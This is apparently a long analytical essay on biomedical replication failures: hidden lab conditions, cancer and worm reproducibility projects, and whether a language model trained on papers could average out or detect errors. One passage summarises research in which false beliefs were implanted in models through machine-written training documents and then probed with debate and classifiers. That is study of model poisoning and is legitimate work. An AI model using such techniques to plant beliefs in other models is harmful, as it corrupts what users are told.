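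Bissell proposes that replicators consult the original authors and, if that fails, visit their laboratory or invite one of them over. She suspected that Amgen would have confirmed far more than 11% of the landmark papers it tested this way. But Amgen's scientists did occasionally work in the authors' laboratories, and some of those authors could not repeat their own results. Bissell accepts that some papers are wrong, but trusts that repeated failures by careful scientists will weed them out. In the blog post *Replication backlash* (2013), a statistician sympathised with researchers who feel that a few frauds have put everyone under suspicion, but disagreed with most of her argument and welcomed the backlash as a sign of how strong the push for replication had become.

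Some scientists whose findings failed to replicate in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology defended their work in similar terms. Erkki Ruoslahti co-authored a study of a peptide given alongside a cancer drug to mice with prostate tumours. After the project published its first five replications, he told Science News that the teams "didn't do any troubleshooting". When the project ended, Johnson (2021) reported in *Study can't confirm lab results for many cancer experiments* that Ruoslahti said other scientists had reproduced the result many times. By then, a company Ruoslahti had started was testing the compound in people with pancreatic cancer.

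### What the published methods leave out

The scientists who ran the cancer project agree that papers omit a great deal. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, describes the obstacles, including that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone.

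| What the team needed | What it found for the 193 experiments |
|---|---|
| Original data | At least some public for 4; raw data from the authors for 31; summaries for 27; nothing for 131 |
| A complete protocol | None; few clarifications needed for 17, some for 77, moderate for 60, strong or extreme for 39 |
| Materials that nobody sold or stored publicly | Requested for 136; authors offered to share for 94 |
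| Help from the original authors | Extremely or very helpful for 79; less helpful for 53; no help or no reply for 61 |

Even where the team needed few clarifications, a paper might lack catalogue numbers for materials or the cell density at which DNA was added. In one of the worst cases, a reader could not tell how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, or on which days to take measurements. The peptide paper gave no detailed protocol for making the peptide or growing the tumours, so the replicating laboratory grew the tumours in its usual way. Ruoslahti may well be right that the replication differed from the original, but the gaps in the paper made some difference inevitable.

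A complete protocol did not solve the problem either. Reviewers approved plans for 87 experiments, and the team started 76 of them. Of those, 51 needed changes to the plan, and the team could fully make the changes in only 21. One experiment on brain tumours required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped. Errington and colleagues don't count this against the original claim, because the team never got to test it. A company interested only in whether it could use the finding might well have recorded a failure.

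Other laboratories have met the same gaps. *Reproducibility and Consistency of Isolation Protocols for Fibroblasts, Smooth Muscle Cells* reports a failure to isolate one type of human cell with a method that had worked in rabbits. The earlier report omitted the enzyme concentrations, the shaking conditions and the centrifuge speed. Any of these might explain the failure, but so might the change of species. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports that fast published methods for breaking mouse breast tissue into single cells released very few cells of one type the researchers wanted. They concluded only that the methods are hard to use without every detail from the original authors, and declined to conclude that the methods don't work.

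### Disagreements that laboratories traced to a cause

In a few cases, scientists have found the condition responsible. Colleagues of Bissell's at the biotechnology company Genentech could not reproduce the shape of her cell colonies, although they had worked in her laboratory and knew the method well. The two groups exchanged cells and gels and traced the problem to Genentech's cells, which had come from an outside cell bank.

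In another of her examples, a collaborator using cells from a cell bank could not convincingly repeat her group's results. The bank's cells were reliable, but her group's original cells, which came from another investigator, had changed while growing in culture. Her group worked out how the changed cells differed and published a new interpretation of the data, which kept the observation but replaced its first explanation. If a paper had already attributed the result to that cell line in general, a failed repeat would have been a fair warning that the claim was too broad.

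*A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) describes a much more systematic search. Five research centres measured how strongly eight drugs slowed the growth of one line of non-cancerous breast cells. They all started with cells from the same stock, the same drugs and a detailed protocol, but their first estimates of the dose that halves growth differed by up to 200-fold.

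One of the centres then looked for the reasons and found that another had estimated the number of living cells from their ATP, a molecule that stores energy, instead of counting them under a microscope. For the drug neratinib, the two methods gave almost the same maximum effect. For etoposide and palbociclib, the results differed by about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, probably because these drugs also change the size or metabolism of the surviving cells. A centre that tested the ATP method only on neratinib would have had good reason to trust it. Another centre counted cells, but its image software included dead ones.

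Results varied less between stocks of the cells from different laboratories than between centres testing the same stock, although the team had expected genetic differences between stocks to be important. The disagreement came from the test, not from the cells as in Bissell's examples, and nobody could have predicted that from the protocol.

Two years after the first round, a newly hired technician at the lead centre repeated the measurements with fresh materials and got results indistinguishable from the old ones. Agreement across the five centres also improved. For 90% of the estimated doses, the standard error was within about 2.5-fold, though this is not directly comparable with the earlier 200-fold figure, which was the largest gap. One centre still used ATP in the final round. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making a large study reproducible adds about 20% to its cost. They also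 found that most discrepancies were irreproducible, which made it hard to identify the cause of any particular one.

Research on ageing has a long history of such disputes. *A long journey to reproducible results* (Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips, 2017) begins with a phone call Lithgow had received about 15 years earlier. A colleague had spent nearly a year failing to repeat one of Lithgow's best-known results and was about to publish the failure. The three later worked together to measure the lifespan of tiny worms in California, New Jersey and Oregon. According to the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*, they needed more than a year of pilot experiments and "discussion of methods in excruciating detail" to remove nearly all systematic differences in survival. Phillips told the university that they had written hundreds of pages of procedures.

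Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds*, report lifespans for 22 strains of worm, from more than 21,000 observations. On average, lifespans did not differ between the three laboratories. But about 15% of the total variation came from differences between repeats within the same laboratory, and repeating a test a month later could change the result as much as testing another species. In one strain, each batch either had many early deaths or lived long, with nothing in between. The team did not find the cause of the variation, though the evidence suggested it was not the experimenter, the laboratory, the batch of materials, the temperature or the humidity. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, a 2025 review of the project, still attributes the 15% to possible "unknown factors".

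A condition that affects the result can also be stated in the methods section. Several groups had reported that lung cells from old mice form fewer organoids, which are small tissue-like clusters grown in a dish. They had purified the cells with a sorting machine, which exposes them to physical stress. *Aging remodels progenitor and niche interactions in lung regeneration* used magnetic beads instead. Adding the machine step sharply reduced organoid growth, especially for cells from old mice, so the sorting may have caused some of the apparent effect of age. The earlier experiments were repeatable, but their causal claim was probably too strong.

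### How much of the failure can hidden conditions explain?

These cases prove that a hidden condition can make two competent laboratories disagree. They don't show how often this happens, partly because a search that finds an explanation makes a better paper than one that finds none. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* mentions prominent studies in which scientists could not reproduce an effect on ageing despite trying hard to find out why.

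If missing details caused most of the cancer project's failed replications, its replications should have succeeded more often when the original authors shared materials or explained their methods well. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* found no consistent link between success and either kind of help. This counts against the view, but not decisively, because the comparison covers only 50 experiments, all of which produced a result. The team sometimes dropped an experiment when the original authors refused to share a vital material, so the comparison may be missing the cases in which help mattered most.

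The same paper describes a more direct test from psychology. After critics blamed failed replications on poor copies of the original studies, Ebersole and colleagues revised the protocols with advice from experts and the original authors. The revised protocols succeeded no more often than the criticised ones. Experiments on cells are probably more sensitive to differences in handling than questionnaires are, so this result may not apply to biology.

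*Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* is part of a dispute over two large programmes that tested drugs on cancer cell lines and got results that did not agree well. One explanation was that the programmes had used different protocols. But one programme had also tested two drugs at two of its own sites, using the same panel of cell lines and identical protocols. The results from the two sites correlated at 0.57 for one drug and 0.39 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was about as poor as the agreement between the two programmes.

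A defender of the view could answer that the two sites must have differed in some way that the protocol did not cover, as the five centres in the breast-cell study did. That may be true, but the same answer could be given after any failed replication, since no two experiments are alike in every respect. It becomes evidence for the view only when someone names the condition, changes it and sees the result change, as scientists did with the lung cells.

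The cancer project's reviewers skipped that step with one replication, which tested whether a type of drug kills cells of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed other lines of the same cancer, and no reviewer objected. After the result came out negative, reviewers said the different lines were the likely reason. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original. Nobody had tested whether the different lines explained the result. Errington and colleagues acknowledge that they could, but refused to relabel the result "inconclusive".

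Ruoslahti's demand for troubleshooting raises a related difficulty. The project did troubleshoot some experiments. In one, the team injected mice with tumour cells that should have glowed, and planned to start giving a drug once the glow reached a set brightness. The mice became ill but did not glow enough. The team then selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to find the right timing. It could do both without knowing whether the drug worked.

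Adjusting the method until the drug appears to work is riskier. If a drug does nothing, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such result is about 40%. A laboratory that stops at its first success will "replicate" some false findings, even if its staff are honest. This makes it hard to know how much weight to give Bissell's report that her group always succeeds eventually.

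In the cancer project, nearly all the positive effects were weaker in the replications than in the original experiments. Random differences in unstated conditions would not explain this, because they should make some effects stronger. Perhaps the original researchers had tuned their conditions until the effect was strong, so almost any change would weaken it. But the same pattern would appear without any unstated conditions, because small experiments and selective publication exaggerate the original effects.

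A more cautious version of the view is only that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. Almost everyone accepts this, including the scientists who ran the cancer project. Anne Plant went further, arguing that, without fraud, "all studies provide useful, although incomplete, information". A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Better Ways to Evaluate Research Results* called that a non sequitur, because technical errors and statistical flukes also produce results, which can mislead. The traced cases support the cautious version well, but they give little reason to believe that unstated conditions explain most failures.

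### What a planner would be missing

Even if the view is right, a planner can't simply trust the literature. Suppose blocking protein K slows cartilage loss only in mice on a certain diet, which nobody recorded. If one laboratory in five uses that diet, the planner's next experiment has at best a one-in-five chance of showing the effect. For that experiment, the planner is no better off than if four out of five such claims were false.

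Testing more sets of conditions improves the chance of finding a suitable one. If a laboratory tries five sets, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being suitable, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Abandoning K after one failure might therefore mean losing a real treatment, which is Bissell's worry. If the claim is false, however, the same search could turn up only flukes. And a drug that works only on one diet may not help many patients, so the condition itself would be important information.

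Hidden conditions would also affect how a planner should read papers that disagree. In the worm project, a compound called NP1 lengthened median life by about 30% in strains of one species and shortened it by about 30% in a strain of another. A system that averaged the two results would predict no effect and be wrong about both. Here the strain is on record, so a careful reader can keep the results apart. If the difference had come from something unrecorded, such as how someone handled the dishes, the papers would seem to contradict each other.

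A literature-trained system would have some advantages over a human reader. It could compare thousands of methods sections and find that one group had sorted its cells by machine while another had not. It might also have learned general advice, such as the warning about flasks. But it could not work out which flasks a group used in 2010 if the group never said, and it could not visit the laboratory to watch. Asking the group might not help either. Teytelman (2018), in *No more excuses for non-reproducible methods*, notes that even the original researchers can struggle to recall such details years later. And nobody could explain why one batch of worms dies early and the next lives long, because no one has found out.

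## The view that a capable reader can correct for the errors

People who hold the third view accept that many published claims are wrong, but they don't think a model trained on the papers must be wrong as often. A historian can write a reliable account of a war from unreliable letters. Similarly, a model could average over many papers, give more weight to sources with a good record, and detect claims that contradict findings in other fields. If this worked well enough, a planner could correct much of the literature without running an experiment.

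### Averaging many papers

Suppose several papers report whether blocking protein K slows cartilage loss. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. A reader who sides with the majority of five papers will be right 68% of the time. That rises to 85% with 25 papers and about 98% with 101.

Following the majority makes errors more likely when most papers are wrong. If each paper has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 will be right 15% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the papers are right or wrong independently of one another. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being right, but the 25 papers come from five groups of five, and the papers in each group used the same supplier's mice, so that they are all right or all wrong together. The majority will then be right 68% of the time, no more often than with five independent papers. The count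 also omits laboratories that found no effect and published nothing.

Language models don't count papers, but training can have much the same effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess. They trained models to predict the next move in records of human games. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another only from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at a level of about 1500.

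Weak chess players often find the good move, and their blunders differ. A model trained on their games learns roughly how often people play each move in a given position. If it chose moves in the same proportions, it would blunder about as often as they do. But its users can lower a setting called temperature until it almost always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that copies the proportions can never outperform the best player it learned from, but a model that picks the most likely move sometimes can.

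Another of their models, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The moves in these games varied less, and the team thinks this left too little disagreement for a vote to resolve. If most good players make the same mistake, a vote will select it. Zhang and colleagues also stressed that their models had only removed errors and not found solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

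In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved from chess to facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. This can work even when most experts are wrong, because their wrong answers differ. If a question has 50 possible answers, 20 experts will agree on the right one, while the other 80 are spread over 49 wrong ones. Which gene is behind a disease is a question of this kind. But whether K drives cartilage loss has only two possible answers, so the 80 mistaken experts would all give the same wrong one and outnumber the 20 who are right.

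Abreu and colleagues recognised that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so in another experiment each expert wrote more often about what they knew well. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This is encouraging for biology, where specialists in a protein write most of the papers on it. But those specialists are also the people most likely to share the mice, cell lines and antibodies used to study it.

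*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests shared errors more directly. It trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared with one right and one wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the right one 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying frequencies. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule, the right one got only 49%. Models with up to three billion parameters did not favor the right solution in this case either. When solutions from the false rule outnumbered the right ones by three to two, the model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

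Krestnikov could not explain one exception, in which the models slightly favored the truth over a false rule that corrupted only the first step of a calculation. The models were also tiny by current standards and learned only mathematics. Still, an antibody that binds the wrong protein is more like a false rule than like random errors, because it can cause the same error in every laboratory that uses it.

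### Giving reliable sources more weight

A reader who can tell good papers from bad ones will do much better than one who counts them all equally. Suppose five of the 25 papers on K come from careful laboratories and are each right 90% of the time, while the other twenty are each right 52.5% of the time, so the average is still 60%. The majority of all 25 is right about 86% of the time, but the majority of the five careful papers is right 99% of the time.

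In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model can learn during training which sources deserve this extra weight. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, then trained a model on statements linking the aliases to the people and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Statements from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, and those from the unreliable source never did.

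The team next trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions or answers. The model absorbed more of the reliable source's statements, although nothing in this stage rewarded it for doing so. It had in effect learned which source to learn from, which the team called implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the strings no longer predicted which statements were true. In one test, the model absorbed statements from a source it had not seen before even better than those from the reliable one, a result that remains puzzling.

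The questions and answers in this experiment served as an answer key. Biology has no such key, so a model that reads papers can learn only which laboratories tend to agree with the others. That is useful if the others are mostly right, but a laboratory that correctly disputes a popular claim would look unreliable.

Later experiments suggest that the source of a claim often has little effect on whether a model learns it. Slocum and colleagues, who taught a model falsehoods about cakes and gravity, varied the credibility of their training documents by attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The model absorbed the falsehoods equally well each time. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but it mattered more whether the documents stated the falsehood clearly and agreed with each other.

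*The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, offers a possible reason. Developers usually train models on mixed documents without labels showing their source, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. Style may distinguish a journal article from a forum post, but it will hardly help a model tell a careful cancer paper from a careless one in the same journal.

Developers could add the missing labels to each biology paper, giving its laboratory, cell line and antibodies. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar method, which puts each document's web address before its text during training. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source. With labeled biology papers, a model could in principle learn that papers using a particular antibody repeatedly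 conflict with the rest.

A model can also see the source when it reads a document to answer a question. Two studies of this situation reached rather different conclusions. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models read conflicting statements from invented sources and clearly preferred the sources that would have a better reputation if they were real. In a larger study, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different number. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whether the outlet was reliable or not. The outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

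The results are compatible because a model can prefer the more reputable of two sources without knowing how far to trust either. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that larger and newer models were better at recognising when the outlet's number was closer to the truth than their own, but no better at weighing the outlet. Models did better when they were first asked to rate the outlet. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

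Track records look more promising. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) mentions work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in others based on past interactions. A planner could use a laboratory's record of successful replications in the same way, but few laboratories have one because other scientists have tried to repeat so few of their experiments.

Without track records, a program can judge documents by how well they agree with each other. *CrEst* (2025) treats a document as more credible the closer its meaning is to that of the other documents on the same question. Two papers had linked the receptor GPR21 to obesity using mice from the same supplier, and a single paper from Amgen showed that the mice were faulty. A method like *CrEst*'s would probably have favoured the two papers over Amgen's.

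### Noticing contradictions

A false claim can also conflict with facts from other fields. Suppose every paper on protein K says that it drives cartilage loss, but a genetics paper describes families who lack a working K gene and get arthritis as often as anyone else, and a chemistry paper reports that compounds like C break down in joint fluid within an hour. A cartilage specialist might never see either paper, but a model might have learned from both. This is the best part of the case for a capable reader, because the errors in the papers on K don't have to be independent. The papers could all share one mistake and still conflict with the family study.

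The position of the GPR21 gene is public, so a reader who compared it with the supplier's method of deleting the gene in mice could have suspected that the deletion also damaged *Rabgap1*. But Amgen's team still had to breed new mice to find out whether that damage mattered.

The value of such checks depends on how often false claims conflict with other knowledge. Suppose half of all claims are false, and genetic evidence conflicts with 30% of the false claims and, because it is sometimes wrong, 5% of the true ones. A claim that conflicts with the genetics then has only a 14% chance of being true. One that passes has a 58% chance, up from 50%. If it also passes equally good and independent checks against chemistry and physiology, the chance is 71%. A reader therefore has strong reason to doubt a claim that fails one check, but only weak reason to trust a claim that passes, unless they can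 run many different checks.

The 30% might be too generous. Biologists usually test ideas that fit what they already know, so a published false claim has often passed some of these checks before anyone did the experiment. Biology may also offer fewer firm facts to check against than physics does. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that biology has no "first principles" for simulating living things comparable to the physical laws that let scientists simulate the weather. A strict reader would also reject some surprising claims that are true, such as the claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which many doctors once found hard to believe.

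Language models resist blatant falsehoods, such as the one about gravity, better than plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model can reason its way out of a falsehood it has learned. Letting it reason for longer hardly helped. In another test, the trained model usually kept its false belief even after a second model spent four rounds of debate pointing out contradictions. It sometimes cited supporting details from the documents that had misled it.

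The team also used a simple classifier to try to distinguish true statements from implanted falsehoods based on a smaller model's internal activity. The classifier detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This could mean that the model had information about what was false but didn't use it in its answers. It could also mean that the classifier had picked up some quirk of the machine-written documents, as Slocum and colleagues point out. All these models are much weaker than today's best, which may be better at tracing a contradiction to its source, but would still need to have learned a fact that contradicts the claim.

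### How much could anyone infer from existing data?

Some people think a much more intelligent reader could learn far more from existing data than scientists have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued for this with a story in his essay *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, a world full of Einsteins receives a message of about four million bits through flickering stars. Over the following decades, people work out that the message shows objects in another universe, and they deduce much of that universe's physics from a few more messages. Eventually they gain access to the senders' scientific papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

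Yudkowsky claims that Einstein "did not come within a million light-years of making efficient use" of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. He also accepts that repeating a message adds no information, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far beyond anything the people in his story achieve.

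A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. A webcam cannot detect the attraction, and more footage would not help much, because each new frame mostly repeats what earlier ones showed. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that shut out the wind to measure this kind of force. Titotal concludes that "intelligence is not magic" and that observations "need to be fit for purpose". He writes that an AI with the same information could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

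Both essays are about physics, where a few simple laws explain a great deal. Writers on biology tend to side with titotal. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that AI could learn to predict protein shapes because structural biologists had already produced the examples and had ways to check the answers. "There is no Cancer Data Bank," it says, and the missing data have to be "grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging". Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, about what an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could do for biology. It questions whether such a system could reach its full potential "given the dearth of high-quality datasets".

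Reis-Filho and Chang, writing about superintelligence in biomedicine, note that answers in mathematics and software can be tested quickly, whereas a test in a whole organism or a patient can take years. Hahnel, in *BioSingularity. The substrate determines the ceiling*, adds that a model fitted to observations learns both real patterns and biases, and cannot distinguish them without help. According to Hahnel, the field's solution is to give models the results of experiments in which scientists deliberately changed something. Semafor is more optimistic about AI, but predicts that discoveries will come from finding patterns in "new biological information at scale", not from rereading old papers.

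Most of these replies concern discovering cures, which requires far more information than sorting true published claims from false ones. If a claim has even odds of being true, a reader needs only one bit of information to settle it. A model might get part of that information from the number of animals, the size of the effect or a detail of the methods, and it could check for these signs across millions of papers. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on this narrower question than his apple example suggests.

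But his own limits apply here. Ten papers that used the same faulty mice are close to one message repeated ten times. If nobody recorded what the mice ate, a reader can learn about their diet only from something on record that correlates with it, such as the laboratory's usual supplier. If nothing on record does, a more intelligent reader can't learn about it either.

### What the view has to show

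This view depends on errors in different papers being largely independent, and on unreliable papers differing from reliable ones in ways a reader can detect in the text. Each condition can partly make up for the absence of the other. If twenty papers used the same mislabelled cells, their errors would not be independent, but a reader who recognised the name of the cell line could discount them all. If nothing in the text revealed which papers were careless, independent errors would still tend to cancel out, provided there were enough papers and most were right.

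If papers share a fault that readers cannot see, neither averaging their results nor weighing some papers more heavily than others will correct for it. Only a conflict with another field could expose the fault. Averaging also doesn't help with a claim that no later paper has confirmed or contradicted, because there is only one result. A reader then has to rely on signs within the paper and on what other fields have established.

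Catching some of the errors would still be valuable, but a plan with several steps needs a very good reader. If half of all published claims are false, a plan that depends on five independent claims has about a 3% chance that all five are true. If the reader catches half of the false claims and never rejects a true one, 67% of the remaining claims will be true, and the plan's chance rises to 13%. The reader would have to catch nine out of ten false claims to raise it to 62%.

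## How often findings fail when repeated, and in what way

The last calculation used a round number, assuming that half of all published claims are false, and treated every claim as either true or false. The three views imply different kinds of error. If the record is too unreliable to plan from, many effects should vanish when someone repeats the experiment. If unstated conditions cause most failures, results should vary between laboratories, and some repeats should give stronger effects than the original. Averaging many papers works only if most of them at least get the direction of the effect right.

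### Prominent cancer papers

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology selected high-impact papers from 2010 to 2012. For each one, the team wrote down the protocol and planned analysis, experts reviewed both, and the journal eLife published them before the experiment began, so the team could not quietly drop a disappointing result. Commercial laboratories and university facilities with no stake in the outcome did most of the work. They used enough animals or samples to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the published size.

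The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, covering 158 effects. An effect here is a single comparison, such as the size of tumours in treated and untreated mice. The original authors had interpreted 136 as positive, meaning that a treatment or a gene made a difference, and 22 as null.

How many of these effects replicated depends on what counts as success. Suppose the original experiment found that compound C thickened cartilage by 3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5, and a repeat finds 1.2, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.5. A researcher could honestly report the repeat as a success, since the effect has the same direction, the new estimate lies within the original interval, and pooling the two experiments gives a clearly significant result. But the repeat is not significant by itself, and its interval excludes the original estimate, so a researcher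 could also honestly report it as a failure.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* applied several criteria to the same results. Most of these criteria require numbers, so they can't be applied to effects that the original papers reported only as images.

| Criterion | Positive effects that passed | Null effects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 108 of 136 (79%) | does not apply |
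| Significant in the same direction (for null effects: not significant) | 42 of 97 (43%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Original estimate inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Repeat's estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Repeat's estimate inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
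| Both experiments pooled: significant (for null effects: not significant) | 60 of 97 (62%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The 79% for direction is the highest figure for positive effects, but it is also the easiest to misread, because half of the repeats would have gone in the same direction even if every original result had been pure noise. If some effects always keep their direction and the rest keep it half the time by chance, a score of 79% means that 58% of the effects are of the first kind. The other 21 points come from chance matches among the remaining 42%.

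If the original estimates had been accurate, about 87% of the repeats should have been significant, given their sample sizes. Instead, 43% were significant in the original direction, and another seven of the 97 effects were significant in the opposite direction.

The repeat's estimate fell within the original's confidence interval for 43% of positive effects, while the original's estimate fell within the repeat's confidence interval for 18%. The original experiments were smaller, so their intervals were wider and more likely to contain the other estimate. The prediction interval is wider still because it also allows for chance variation in the repeat. An imprecise original result is therefore harder to contradict than a precise one when the test is whether the repeat's estimate falls within the original's confidence interval or the prediction interval.

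To get an overall score, the team counted how many of the last five criteria each effect passed. Forty percent of the positive effects passed at least three, compared with 80% of the null effects. Thirteen of the 97 positive effects passed all five, and 21 passed none.

The choice of criterion can make one kind of research look less reproducible than another. In animal experiments, 12% of the positive effects were significant again when repeated, compared with 54% in experiments without animals. But the median effect shrank by similar proportions, 84% in animal experiments and 78% in the others. The original effects were smaller in animal experiments, so a similar reduction left more of them too small to detect.

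### Are null results more reliable?

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Replication of null results* that the 80% success rate for null results mostly reflects how the project defined success. The rate therefore may not mean that a planner can trust a paper more when it reports no effect. An experiment on a handful of mice will usually find no significant effect, whether or not the treatment works. A second experiment of the same size will probably find none either, and the pair then counts as a successful replication. Under this definition, small enough experiments would replicate null results almost every time.

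Scientists can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is absent. They decide which effects would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval (90% for a test at the usual 5% level) falls within that range. Pawel and colleagues applied the test to the project's 15 null effects, with a generous cutoff that counted anything below 0.74 standard deviations as negligible. Both the original and the repeat passed in only four of the 15 cases. The cutoff would have had to exceed two standard deviations to match the 11 successes that the project had counted by significance. Pawel and colleagues concluded that the 11 pairs that failed the test were inconclusive and did not show that the null claims were wrong.

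Summaries can overstate the evidence that a compound is safe. Suppose a paper reports that compound C caused no significant liver damage in eight mice. A summary may shorten this to "C does not harm the liver", and an AI system that reads the summary would learn a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

### How much the effects shrank

The median positive effect fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations in the original cancer experiments to 0.43 in the repeats. Of the 97 effects with numerical results, 94 were smaller the second time. If the original estimates had been unbiased, about half would have been smaller. Effects shrank considerably less in psychology, which has had its own replication crisis. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that effects in 307 psychology replications averaged 68% of their original size.

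Selection for statistical significance could explain much of this drop. If the true effect is 0.43 standard deviations and each experiment uses five treated and five untreated mice, the typical significant result will be about 1.8 standard deviations. If journals published only these results, careful repeats would find effects about three-quarters smaller, even without misconduct or hidden differences in experimental conditions. This is only a rough guide, because true effects and experiments vary in size.

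The measure may also exaggerate the drop. An effect in standard deviations is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the variation within the groups. If the laboratories that repeated the experiments had noisier measurements, the effect would be smaller on this scale even if the treatment changed the average by the same amount.

Some of the effects that failed to repeat may have been real but small. The p-values of the non-significant repeats did not differ detectably from an even spread between 0 and 1, which is the pattern expected if none of the effects were real. But with so few experiments, a set of small real effects can look much the same, so the test cannot distinguish a false claim from one that greatly exaggerated a real effect.

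### From effects to whole papers

A planner is usually interested in a paper's main claim, which may rest on several effects. The project published full replication studies for 17 papers, and eLife's editors summarised the result of each. Five replications reproduced important parts of the original paper, four did not reproduce the parts they tested, six had mixed results, and two were impossible to interpret.

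Kane and Kimmelman used these verdicts to estimate the positive predictive value of prominent cancer papers. They counted three of the six mixed cases as successes, which gives eight out of 17, or 47%. They also calculated a lower bound by counting as failures all the papers that the project had planned to study but could not confirm, whatever the reason. This gives eight out of 50, or 16%, which is close to Amgen's 11%. The lower figure is too low as an estimate of how many claims are true, because a study that ran out of money provides little evidence about the claim. But it is a fair estimate of how often someone who sets out to build on a prominent paper will end up with a confirmed result.

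How much a prominent positive paper should change anyone's mind depends on how many of the hypotheses scientists test are true and how many such papers are right. If one in ten of the hypotheses is true and 47% of the papers are right, a paper like this is about eight times more likely to appear when its hypothesis is true than when it is false, which is moderate evidence. If only 16% of the papers are right, the ratio falls to 1.7, which is hardly any evidence. The ratio also falls, to about 2, if 47% of the papers are right but 30% of the hypotheses are true, because the papers then add little to what people could already have guessed.

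### Ordinary papers from Brazil

The cancer papers were famous, so they may have been less or more reliable than average. Surprising claims attract attention and are more often wrong, but prominent journals may check them more carefully. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative avoided this problem by drawing experiments from a wide range of biomedical papers, regardless of how well known they were. The papers were published from 1998 to 2017, mostly by scientists in Brazil.

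The team chose experiments that used one of three common methods. The MTT assay measures how many cells are alive and active by how strongly they change the colour of a dye. RT-PCR measures a gene's activity. The elevated plus maze tests anxiety in rodents, which avoid the maze's open arms when anxious. The team took the first statistically significant comparison in each paper's title or abstract. It excluded experiments that used materials nobody sold or that were likely to cost more than about $1,300 to repeat, so the sample favours simple, cheap experiments.

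The organisers planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments. Each laboratory received the methods as the paper described them, filled in the gaps itself, and did not know the original result or who had obtained it. The organisers asked the original authors for missing details but did not pass on the answers. They explain in an eLife interview, *Reproducibility*, that they wanted to know how often a laboratory can replicate a finding using only the information in the published article. An AI system that plans experiments from the text alone is in much the same position.

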